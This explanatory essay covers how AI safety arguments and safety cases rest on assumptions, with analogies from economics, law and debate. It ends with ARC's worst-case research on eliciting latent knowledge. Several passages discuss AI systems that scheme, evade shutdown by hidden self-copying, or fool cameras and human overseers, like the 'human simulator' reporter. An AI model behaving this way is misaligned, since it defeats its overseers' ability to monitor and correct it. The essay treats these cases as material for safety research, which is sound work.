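# How AI alignment arguments set assumptions aside, and when challenging them helps

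## Assuming something for the sake of argument

A conditional argument shows only that a conclusion holds if a stated assumption holds. Economists, lawyers and engineers often argue this way. So do people who write about AI safety, who might assume that a model cannot do a certain thing, that its human overseer is rational, or that the worst will happen, and then work out what follows. A stipulation is an assumption that people grant for the sake of argument, whether or not anyone believes it.

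Asserting an assumption A means claiming that A is true, while asserting "if A then C" means claiming only that the conclusion C follows from A. A speaker can assert the conditional without being committed to either A or C. To assert C itself, the speaker needs both the conditional and A, or a separate argument for C.

*Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's book about a planning method with military origins, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. "If it stays dry on Friday, we can eat outside" may be true even in a week of storms. A forecast of rain is a reason to doubt that Friday will be dry, and so to doubt the plan, but not to doubt the if-sentence.

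Reasoning from an assumption can be good even if the assumption is false, and people have been getting this slightly wrong for centuries. Wisan's *On Argument Ex Suppositione Falsa* opens with a passage from Galileo's dialogue on the great world systems. Simplicio, who defends the old astronomy, admits that Salviati's case is probable *ex suppositione*, meaning on the supposition that the Earth moves as Copernicus held. He adds that without those motions, everything Salviati has said is "vain and invalid". Simplicio goes too far, because if the Earth stands still, Salviati's conclusion loses its support, but the step from the motion to the conclusion is as good as it was before, and the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

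In August 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) said that existing models lacked the abilities that certain severe risks require, such as irreversible loss of human control, so tests of ability were enough to argue that those models were safe in that respect. The conditional here is that a model without these abilities cannot cause the harm. AISI also asserted the assumption that the models of 2024 lacked them. Someone who wants to reach the same conclusion about a 2026 model can keep the conditional but needs new evidence for the assumption.

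### Threat models, safety cases and inability arguments

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else, perhaps because its training rewarded a poor stand-in for the intended goal.

An analysis cannot cover every way a system might do damage, so it starts from a threat model, a statement of which harms, actors and abilities it covers and which it leaves out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes developers breaking down the abstract claim that their systems "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete ones, such as the claim that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will not leave the server. The analysis in effect assumes away whatever the threat model omits. The misalignment analysis in the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company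 that makes the Claude models, has eight numbered claims, including one that the threat modeling is sufficient.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases first formally appeared in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for an AI system, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

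An inability argument is a safety argument that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm in question. It sounds like a single claim ("the model can't do it"), but Clymer and colleagues break its standard form into six:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, such that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies.
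3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the real users and the system itself.

Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with the last item, since no red team will think of everything.

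*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making such an argument. AISI added that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds for danger. Some models have since reached that point. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided one of its upcoming models needed additional safety measures before launch. A developer in that position can't rely on inability alone and has to argue from safeguards, though AISI expects that even those arguments will usually depend on some claim about what the model cannot do.

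### Three jobs for an assumption

Pointing out that an assumption is false can be a strong objection or a pointless one, depending on why someone made the assumption. The standard way of sorting these reasons comes from a dispute in economics. Milton Friedman had defended economic theory against the charge that its assumptions were unrealistic by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption, and that his claim is false of all three.

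Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, goes through Musgrave's own example, the phrase "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who writes this may mean any of the following:

- Whether the government balances its budget makes no detectable difference to the thing under study. This is a negligibility assumption.
- The result applies where the budget balances, and elsewhere the economist makes no promises. This is a domain assumption.
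- Let us pretend for the moment that the budget balances, and bring in deficits later. This is a heuristic assumption, a way of simplifying a first step.

A negligibility assumption is a factual claim about the size of an effect, so the right response is to measure the effect. Inability arguments contain assumptions like this. For example, users can extend what a model can do by connecting it to other software, known as scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could argue that advances in scaffolding will be too small to make the system dangerous. A critic can refute this by building a scaffold that lets the model complete the proxy tasks.

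A domain assumption limits the cases a result covers. If a result covers only governments with balanced budgets, a government in deficit doesn't refute it. A critic can still ask whether the person citing the result is applying it within its domain, and how much of the world that domain covers. For example, the scope of the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a stated amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new safety case once the system has outrun the buffer. Objecting that models get better after release is therefore weak, because the case already allows for this. A strong objection would be that the company is still citing the case after the buffer has run out.

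Everyone already knows that a heuristic assumption is false, so the useful questions are whether anyone later removes it and whether the result still holds. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another. When astronomical observations became precise enough for the omission to matter, he added the missing forces through a theory of perturbations. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, the AI alignment company Conjecture complains that alignment researchers can skip this stage. They assume a limit on how powerfully an AI system can reshape the world, prove something reassuring about the limited case, and persuade themselves that the limit will hold. Conjecture calls this "not an argument, just a wish". It accepts assuming a limit as a first step towards a solution that works without limits, evidence for a real limit, or a way of enforcing one.

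Two people can make an identically worded assumption for different reasons. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, replaces Musgrave's heuristic category with "tractability", for assumptions that make a problem soluble or easier to solve, and treats the whole typology as a way to classify people's reasons for assuming things. One example is Robert Hall's method for estimating how far firms' prices exceed their costs, which assumes that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations. Hall thought that productivity shocks mattered little for booms and recessions, so for him this was a negligibility assumption. An economist who believes that such shocks drive the business cycle could accept it only to make the equation solvable, and might well reject it.

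Musgrave also conjectured that criticism can change the role an assumption plays without anyone noticing. Suppose an economist says that budget deficits make no difference. When critics show that they do, the economist restricts the theory to countries with balanced budgets. When critics point out how few of those there are, the economist calls the theory a first approximation. Each retreat is legitimate but weakens the theory's claim, and people may go on quoting the original conclusion without the new limits. A safety case could go the same way. Its developer might first claim that improvements after release are negligible, then that the case covers only the model as released, and then that the case is an early draft, while the model stays on sale.

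### Four kinds of challenge

Suppose a developer argues that offering its model through a monitored online service will not lead to a serious cyberattack, because the model cannot find and exploit software flaws without expert help. A critic could object in four different ways.

To challenge an assumption's truth is to argue that it is false or unsupported. If the assumption is that a model can't find flaws on its own, a critic might argue that the testers gave up too early and that the model can find them with better prompting.

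A challenge to relevance is an objection that someone is using the conclusion where the assumption does not hold. For example, an argument may be correct about the model that was tested but not apply to the version now in use, because the developer has since trained the model further on hacking problems.

To challenge the coherence of an assumption is to argue that it conflicts with the other premises or already contains the conclusion. If "cannot exploit software flaws" means "cannot do so in any way that causes serious harm", the developer has assumed what it set out to show. The assumption would conflict with another premise if one part of the case treated the model as hopeless at finding flaws while another relied on it to find and patch flaws in the company's own servers.

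A challenge to the inference objects that the conclusion does not follow even if the assumption is granted. The model may be unable to find flaws and still write excellent fraudulent emails, which are another way into a computer network. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a real example. It discusses the argument that a model lacking stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) cannot cause harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The paper calls it surprising that nobody had proved that every path to harm requires those two abilities, but finds that the complete safety case repairs this gap by examining each path separately and adding controls.

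Safety engineers call a specific doubt a "defeater" if it undermines a claim in a safety case unless someone answers it. A doubt of any of these four kinds can be a defeater.

Researchers sometimes assume the worst on purpose, saying "suppose the model is hostile" to see what would follow. Replying that the model is probably friendly changes the subject. Critics can still object that the assumption is incoherent or that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Once someone drops the "suppose" and bases a decision on the conclusion, critics can also object that the assumption is false or irrelevant.

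### What it costs when the assumption fails

A critic has now persuaded everyone that the assumption is shakier than they thought. How much should they worry? Elementary probability gives an answer:

P(harm) = P(harm|A) × P(A) + P(harm|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(harm|A) is the risk of harm if assumption A holds. The total risk is P(harm|A) times the chance that A holds, plus the risk if A fails times the chance that it fails. A conditional safety argument gives only P(harm|A).

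Suppose A is 95% likely, and the chance of harm is 0.1% if A holds and 10% if it fails. The total chance of harm is then (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 0.095% + 0.5% = 0.595%. About 84% of that comes from cases where A fails, which the argument doesn't cover. If a critic then lowers the estimate of P(A) to 0.80, the total rises to 0.08% + 2% = 2.08%, about three and a half times as high.

If the chance of harm when A fails were instead 0.2%, perhaps because other safeguards would catch the problem, the critic's evidence would lower P(A) by the same amount as before, and the total chance of harm would rise from 0.105% to 0.12%.

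| Chance that A holds | Risk if A holds | Risk if A fails | Total risk | Share from A failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.595% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.08% | 96% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.105% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.12% | 33% |

The value of challenging an assumption depends on how doubtful it is and on what happens if it fails. If the probability of assumption A falls by d, the total probability of harm rises by d × (P(harm|not A) − P(harm|A)), so when the two conditional risks are close, even strong doubt about A matters little. Dewar's terms for these two factors are *vulnerable*, for an assumption that events could easily overturn, and *load-bearing*, for one whose failure would change the conclusion or decision that rests on it. Most nasty surprises come from assumptions that are both. For example, the assumption that the other person will come to dinner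 is both on a first date, but on a spouse's birthday it is load-bearing and not very vulnerable.

The formula has a history in the study of catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use it with a broader A, "the argument is sound", which takes in the theory, the model and the arithmetic as well as any stated assumption. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens given a flaw, the real figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. Flaws at that rate are not far-fetched. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put a certain risk below two in a billion per year by way of about thirty steps, and an error rate of one in ten thousand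 per step would give the whole chain a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers found a real gap in the reasoning. (They fixed it, and the corrected risk was still tiny.)

One objection is that more uncertainty might just as well lower the risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when P(harm|A) is already minute, practically any value for P(harm|not A) will be higher, so doubt about the argument can only raise the total. The effect fades as the stated risk grows. A risk of 10%, for example, might rise only to 10.001%.

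When A is a single assumption, as in the table, each kind of challenge affects the formula differently. A challenge to truth lowers P(A). A challenge to relevance also lowers P(A), but only for the new setting, where it may be close to zero. A challenge to the inference leaves P(A) unchanged and raises P(harm|A). The effect of a challenge to coherence depends on the flaw. If the assumption contains the conclusion, P(harm|A) is zero by definition and all of the risk is in the other term. If the assumption contradicts the other premises, P(harm|A) doesn't describe any possible situation.

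The main weakness of this approach is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in a safety case's main claim as a probability between 0 and 1, and compares the difficulty of estimating it to that of a weather forecaster arriving at a figure like 95%. P(harm|not A) is usually even harder to estimate, because the argument was about the case where A holds. One way around this is to work backwards, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider, by setting an acceptable total risk and calculating what the unknown term would have to be. If a developer will tolerate a total risk of 0.2%, A is 95% likely to hold, and the risk when it holds is 0.1%, then the chance of harm when A fails must be no more than 2.1%. People can debate whether it is believably that low without agreeing on an exact figure.

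Dewar distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Taking an unreliable car to the garage before the dinner is shaping, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is hedging. In the table's first row, making A certain through shaping would cut the total risk from 0.595% to 0.1%. A hedge that cut the risk of failure if A is false from 10% to 0.2% would lower the total almost as far, to 0.105%, without settling the dispute over A.

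## Whether to accept a hypothetical: rules from rationalists, courts and debating

People have to grant an assumption to work out what follows from it, and they often refuse. Members of LessWrong, a web forum where self-described rationalists often discuss AI alignment, have argued since 2009 about whether such refusals are fair. The earliest post in *Hypotheticals*, GreaterWrong's index of their writing on the subject, is Scott Alexander's "The Least Convenient Possible World", from March 2009.

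### The traveller's organs and Bob's salt

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had asked some friends about a doctor in a small rural hospital. Ten patients there are dying, and each needs a different organ. A healthy traveller walks in and mentions that he has no family and that nobody knows where he is. Should the doctor kill him to save the ten? One friend objected that the traveller's organs wouldn't be a genetic match for all ten patients.

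Alexander conceded the biology, but it had let the friend avoid saying whether the killing would be wrong. His rule is to repair the scenario against your own objection. Suppose everyone in the hospital is compatible with everyone else. What should the doctor do now? Someone who still says no has learned that tissue types were never the reason. (The friend mumbled something and wouldn't answer.)

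The rule matters for what people do next. Suppose someone accepts the case for giving most of their money to the poor in Africa, except that corrupt warlords might steal it. If that is the real objection, they should next look for a country without warlords and send the money there. Someone who buys a television instead probably had a different objection. Alexander therefore doesn't let people mention such a fact and then drop the argument. They must either reject the argument's whole basis, or accept the basis and say which fact stops it from applying to the real world.

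His readers kept looking for ways around the dilemma. One suggested that the ten patients draw lots, with the loser's organs going to the other nine. That plan is better than murder, and nobody would have found it by accepting the scenario as given. Another reader then ruled this out by supposing that only the traveller is a match for everyone.

*Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012), by the LessWrong user TimS, argues that contesting the premises of a scenario amounts to changing the subject. Its main example uses the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. Under the code, a person knowingly causes a death only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. In the example, Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob threw salt over his shoulder when he started the fire, sincerely believing that this would protect everyone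 in the building. The question is whether he killed Charlie knowingly.

He didn't, because he thought Charlie was safe. A jury would have to decide whether Bob really believed that, but in the scenario it is a given. TimS agrees that a jury would convict Bob, but a law student has to learn what "knowingly" means, and talking about juries doesn't help with that. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. TimS thinks people who respond that they would call the police are making the same mistake.

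An edit to the post gives its thesis as "Notice and Justify changing the subject", not "Don't change the subject". This claim is weaker than the title's and much easier to defend. It allows critics to attack a premise as long as they know they are doing it and can say why.

The salt example suits TimS's argument unusually well because a written definition fixes the answer, so nothing about Bob's trial could affect it. Moral hypotheticals have no written code to consult, and the answer comes from the listener's judgement.

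### Good reasons to fight back

Some scenarios assume the view in dispute. A commenter on *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* complained that its advice was to "let your opponent define the terms of the debate however he pleases". For example, LessWrong users have argued for years over whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If small harms add up across people, enough specks must outweigh the torture, and only the number is left to discuss. Someone who thinks that harms don't add up in this way should therefore say so at the start.

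Another commenter replied that the dust specks were a test of whether self-described utilitarians really believed in judging acts by the total well-being they produce, and were never meant to convert anyone. Those people already accept the premise, so the scenario can be fair to them but loaded for someone else. TimS thought it was fine to dodge a loaded question, but better to point out that it was loaded.

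Other scenarios require a certainty no one could have. One commenter took a "moral compass" quiz with about a hundred variations on the trolley problem and instructions to treat every stated fact as certain. In one, five children are trapped in a burning building, and the way to save them is to stab a fireman and pull him off his ladder so his body breaks their fall. The commenter doubted anyone could be even 1% confident that such a plan would work, and thought a morality without room for "I might be wrong" leads to horrible outcomes.

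This objection works well against the fireman example but less well against the trolley problem. As someone pointed out in reply, a person standing at the lever may be mistaken about what is on either track but still has to choose, so doubt doesn't favour leaving the lever alone. Doubt counts for more when a plan is elaborate and starts with a definite harm to somebody. Another commenter said that killing one person to save five would be right if all the facts were certain and the act set no precedent, but that in real life such a situation is far less likely than a misunderstanding. Ord and colleagues reason similarly about reports of one-in-a-billion risks, where the chance that the argument is wrong is far larger than the risk it calculates.

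The strongest objection to the charge that refusing a hypothetical changes the subject is that people's moral intuitions are least reliable in bizarre cases. Philosophers ask about trolleys to learn about morality, and they use people's reactions as evidence. But people formed those reactions in ordinary life, where, for example, it is much easier to do harm than good by a drastic act, so a reflex against drastic acts is useful. A listener who refuses to answer may therefore be, in one commenter's words, "changing the subject back to what it was supposed to be".

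That is sometimes right, but if an intuition is unreliable in strange cases, the listener can discount it there and still think about them. And some hypotheticals don't rely on intuition at all. Another commenter suggested separating the two kinds by asking a more exact question. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant has picked one of three doors, the host has opened another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door in the hope of winning a car. "Would you switch?" leaves room for the answer "I like goats!", which "Does switching improve your chance of winning the car?" rules out.

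### What an imaginary case can prove

Some people object to imaginary cases altogether, on the ground that nothing about the real world can follow from them. The philosopher Michael Huemer met this objection from Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, who hold that people ought to act in their own interest. His answer, which EconLog, an economics blog, reprinted in 2014, is that the objection is a mistake in logic. He gives the form of a typical argument:

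1. According to moral theory T, A would be the right thing to do if situation S arose.
2. If S arose, A would be the wrong thing to do.
3. Therefore T is false.

Both premises are about an imaginary situation, but the conclusion is about the actual world. Nobody has to believe that S will ever happen.

Huemer then explains why people use S when real cases are available. A thought experiment provides what he calls conceptual controls, which let a person change one factor and hold the rest fixed. In an example he borrows from David Hume, the paper money in every wallet and safe doubles overnight and nothing else changes. The country would still have the same factories and labour, so it would be no richer, and sellers could double their prices. No government could run this experiment, because new money reaches some people before others and disturbs the economy in other ways.

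Daniel Kendrick, an EconLog reader, objected to the way Huemer controlled for other factors in an argument against egoism. Huemer had imagined someone on the way to work who has a disintegration ray and finds a homeless man blocking the path. Egoists reply that vaporising him would be against their interests, since they might go to prison, feel guilty, or lose someone who could have been of value to them later. Huemer stipulates each of these away. Kendrick compared this to imagining a world exactly like ours except that water freezes at 50 degrees. A world in which the man was of no possible value to anyone would have to differ from ours in so many other ways that our verdict on the killing might change too.

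Kendrick's point shows that Huemer's argument works only if S is possible. On the philosopher David Lewis's influential theory of such "if" sentences, any sentence about what would happen in an impossible situation is automatically true. If S were impossible, both of Huemer's premises would be true even if T were correct, so the conclusion would no longer follow. Hume's doubled money passes this test because it involves no contradiction, although nobody could bring it about. The disintegration ray probably passes too, if the scenario concerns one unusual man and leaves the rest of society unchanged. Another reader, Hansjörg Walther, suggested that the egoist could escape the argument more easily by claiming only that the theory holds in all the cases people can expect to meet. Excluding strange cases then becomes what Musgrave called a domain assumption. The ray no longer counts against the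 egoist's theory, but the egoist can no longer claim that the theory holds everywhere.

A thought experiment can also go wrong through an unstated assumption. Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments presented in a picturesque way, and can be wrong in the same ways. In his example, a long rod is cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size. Out in space, the rod drifts at a slant towards the slot, staying parallel to it. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving and has become shorter than the slot, so it passes through. But seen from the rod, the slot is moving and has become too short for the rod to pass. This seems to show that the shrinking isn't real.

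The shrinking is real, but the mistake was to assume that a rod and slot that are parallel when seen from the plate are also parallel when seen from the rod. In relativity, a change of viewpoint also rotates objects that lie at a slant to the motion, and the tilt lets the longer rod slip through the shorter slot. The rod therefore passes through in both views. Norton finds the error by writing out the story as numbered premises, including the premise that the two views are the same with rod and slot switched. Refusing to discuss rods in space would not have brought a critic any closer to finding it.

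Granting a premise can even be a way to attack an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes Judith Thomson's reply to the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person with a right to life. Thomson did not believe the premise but allowed it. She then imagined waking up to find that music lovers had connected you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. He has a right to life, and yet it would seem that you may unhook yourself. If so, the conclusion about abortion doesn't follow from the premise, and the long quarrel over whether a fetus is a person can wait. (Her opponents can respond with a different version of the story, in which the verdict comes out the other way.)

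### Facts a court will assume

Unlike LessWrong, courts have a judge who can say when someone has changed the subject, and rules about which assumptions to grant and for how long. In an American federal lawsuit, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss before anyone has produced evidence. The judge then decides whether the law would give the plaintiff a remedy if everything in the complaint were true. At this stage, the defendant can't argue that the allegations are false, and the judge can't dismiss the case because they sound unlikely.

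The rule covers facts, though, not conclusions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another. They mostly alleged that the companies had behaved alike, which the court was willing to assume, "even if doubtful in fact". But companies can behave alike without conspiring, and judges need not accept a "legal conclusion couched as a factual allegation". The court therefore would not assume the agreement from a bare assertion, and the complaint failed.

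The court was cautious because granting too much can be expensive. A plaintiff who gets past this stage can demand documents and testimony. This process, called discovery, can account for as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit, and a defendant facing that bill might pay to settle even a weak claim.

Used properly, the rule lets a court settle a question of law cheaply, and protects plaintiffs from a judge who doesn't believe them. The assumption is also temporary, since a plaintiff who survives the motion must go on to prove the facts. But judges have to separate facts from conclusions, and where they draw the line can conceal a judgement about what is likely. Two years later the court divided over that line in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, in which a Muslim man detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001 accused the attorney general and the head of the FBI of discrimination. FindLaw's *Ashcroft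 v. Iqbal Case Summary* explains that the majority treated his central allegations as legal conclusions and so refused to assume they were true. Justice Souter, whose dissent is quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal organisation, thought the court had to accept them however sceptical it felt. He would have made an exception only for fantastic allegations, such as "claims about little green men, or the plaintiff's recent trip to Pluto".

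### Fiat and the kritik

Policy debate, a contest popular in American high schools and universities, has a rule for granting assumptions and a well-known way of getting around it. The affirmative team proposes a plan, such as more federal spending on ocean exploration, and the negative team argues against it. Under a convention called *fiat* (Latin for "let it be done"), everyone assumes that the government enacts the plan. The negative team can't win by arguing that Congress would never pass it, because the teams are debating whether the government should enact it.

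Fiat lets the affirmative assume only that the plan is enacted. The affirmative can't also assume that the money buys good submarines or that rival navies won't respond, so the negative can still argue that the plan would fail or make things worse. Without the convention, every debate would become an argument about whether Congress would pass the plan. The drawback is that students may spend a year comparing policies without asking what it would take to get them adopted, or which compromises along the way would ruin them.

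Since the 1990s, many negative teams have preferred to attack the thinking behind the plan. They call this a *kritik*, from the German. If the affirmative wants more naval patrols because a certain country is a threat, a kritik might argue that treating the country as a threat helps to make it one, and that the judge should reject the plan for relying on that outlook. Some teams go further and attack fiat too. They argue that no law passes when the judge votes, so the judge should consider which ways of thinking the debaters are encouraging in the room.

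The kritik lets a team question an assumption that both sides would otherwise take for granted. But a team can use much the same kritik against almost any plan, without learning anything about ships. Affirmative teams often answer that the judge should compare the consequences of policies, or that the government could send the patrols and drop the hostile outlook. The second answer offers a useful test of any kritik, which is whether the case for the plan depends on the assumption the kritik objects to.

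### "We would just unplug it"

Suppose someone writing about AI asks readers what would happen if nobody could unplug a misaligned system. A reader replies, "We would just unplug it."

This reply doesn't answer the question, just as suggesting a call to the police doesn't answer the trolley problem. Let A be the assumption that people can shut the system down. The writer is asking about P(harm|not A), the risk if they can't, and the reader has answered with an opinion about P(A). Both probabilities affect the total risk, but even a reader who is sure of P(A) can't work out P(harm|not A) from it.

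Alexander would have the reader repair the scenario, perhaps by supposing that the system has copied itself onto thousands of machines whose owners don't know it is there. The reader might then say that it would do no harm anyway, because anything so intelligent would be kind. In that case the two sides should be arguing about whether intelligence brings kindness. Or the reader might say that people would be in serious trouble in that scenario, but that in reality they can always pull the plug. Alexander allows this reply, but it comes with an obligation, like the search for a country without warlords. The reader has to defend the assumptions behind "we would just unplug it", namely that somebody will notice the problem in time and have the authority and nerve to act, that the switch will reach every copy, and that the people who depend on the system can manage without it.

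The courts' distinction between facts and conclusions also helps people who write hypotheticals. "Nobody can unplug it" is a conclusion, while the hidden copies are a fact that a reader can grant and reason from. Another story might supply a different fact, such as that everyone knows where the system is but three hospitals would lose power along with it. The right response depends on which fact is given, since hidden copies call for a search and the hospitals need backup generators. The bare stipulation can also hide further assumptions. If "cannot be unplugged" turns out to mean that the system foresees and defeats anything people try, the writer has assumed the catastrophe. If engineers in the same story pause the system every night to retrain it, the story contradicts itself.

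A debating judge would let the writer assume by fiat that nobody can switch the system off, but the writer would still have to argue that such a system would hurt someone. A reader who preferred a kritik could ask why the story starts after a company has chosen to build something it can't switch off, which leaves out the people who made that choice. That may well be the better question, but it changes the subject, and under the amended rule of *Please Don’t Fight the Hypothetical* the reader should say so and explain why the change is worth making.

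The reader can easily justify objecting "We would just unplug it" if the writer goes on to conclude that a company should withdraw its chatbot, which runs in a single data centre with a working switch. The objection fairly challenges whether the reasoning about the unstoppable system applies to this chatbot, without affecting whether that reasoning is sound. The writer now has to show how the chatbot could get beyond its operators' control, and the reader has to show that someone would use the switch in time.

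## Assuming the worst: the search for counterexamples in eliciting latent knowledge

Some alignment researchers propose a method for training a safe AI system, assume that everything outside their control goes badly, and look for a way the method could fail. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described this approach in *My research methodology* (2021). Researchers who follow it cannot defend a method by saying that a failure is unlikely.

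### Any plausible story will do

Christiano wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such a system depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out.

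He alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might work and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm. He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning that it makes the system so much costlier or weaker that developers who used it would be at a disadvantage.

A plausible story has to be coherent and fit what people know about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story must be, Christiano replied that he treats one as "basically plausible until proven implausible".

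Christiano tests a story by adding detail. In one story, an AI system predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, and never forms any concept of the things people care about. Christiano noticed that the system would then have to simulate the computer it was running on, which is impossible, so the story failed. But a system with a less detailed but still alien picture of the world would cause the same trouble, so a revised story replaced the first. Showing that a worst-case story is incoherent can therefore defeat it, at least until someone repairs it, but objecting that it isn't true, for example because "no network would learn physics that way", can't.

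This sets a very high bar, but Christiano thinks it may make the search easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is quicker than working out how it would behave in practice, and he can use toy examples without forecasting what future AI will look like. In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives. He thought failure would also be useful if it turned up simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. The Alignment Research Center admits that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

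### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is ARC's best-known use of the method. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses in its calculations but that doesn't appear in its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and produces a video of what the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would like.

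Many of the possible action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the trick in its calculations, and the problem is how to get that information out of it. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a clever enough plan could fool those too, and the owners would have to keep adding safeguards as their own security system found ways around them.

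The obvious solution is to add a "reporter", an extra network component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough that they know the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when they don't. Christiano and colleagues find this hope reasonable at first sight.

Their counterexample is that two different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, the simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes. After a theft that nobody could detect, the translator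 answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce, not that it would produce the simulator. Under their rules, that uncertainty is enough reason to look for a better strategy.

### Builder and breaker

The report presents this search as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

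The breaker may assume anything about how the predictor works inside, however improbable, unless it is logically inconsistent or physically impossible. In the report, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams of variables ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") with arrows showing which depend on which. A real network would be much messier, but Christiano and colleagues reply that it would be strange for a strategy to work on messy predictors and fail on tidy ones. But the breaker must show the reporter giving an unmistakably wrong answer to a clear question, even though the model has the information to do better.

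The builder can't assume anything convenient about what the predictor has learned. The builder's strategy can also use only a little more computing power than training the same system without safeguards.

The human simulator is a counterexample to the first strategy, so the builder changes who supplies the answers. One person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and labels the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and concludes that all is well. In training, a reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

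The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the translator in training, because a person could understand any trick that another person can devise. It fails when the vault's AI system uses a trick based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder proposes to teach the humans. AI assistants would do science for them, and people with this better understanding would operate the vault and label the results. The report assumes that the assistants are honest and competent, although they might be misaligned themselves. This assumption looks odd in a worst-case analysis, but it makes the breaker's next counterexample stronger, much as Judith Thomson's violinist argument is a stronger reply because it grants that a fetus is a person.

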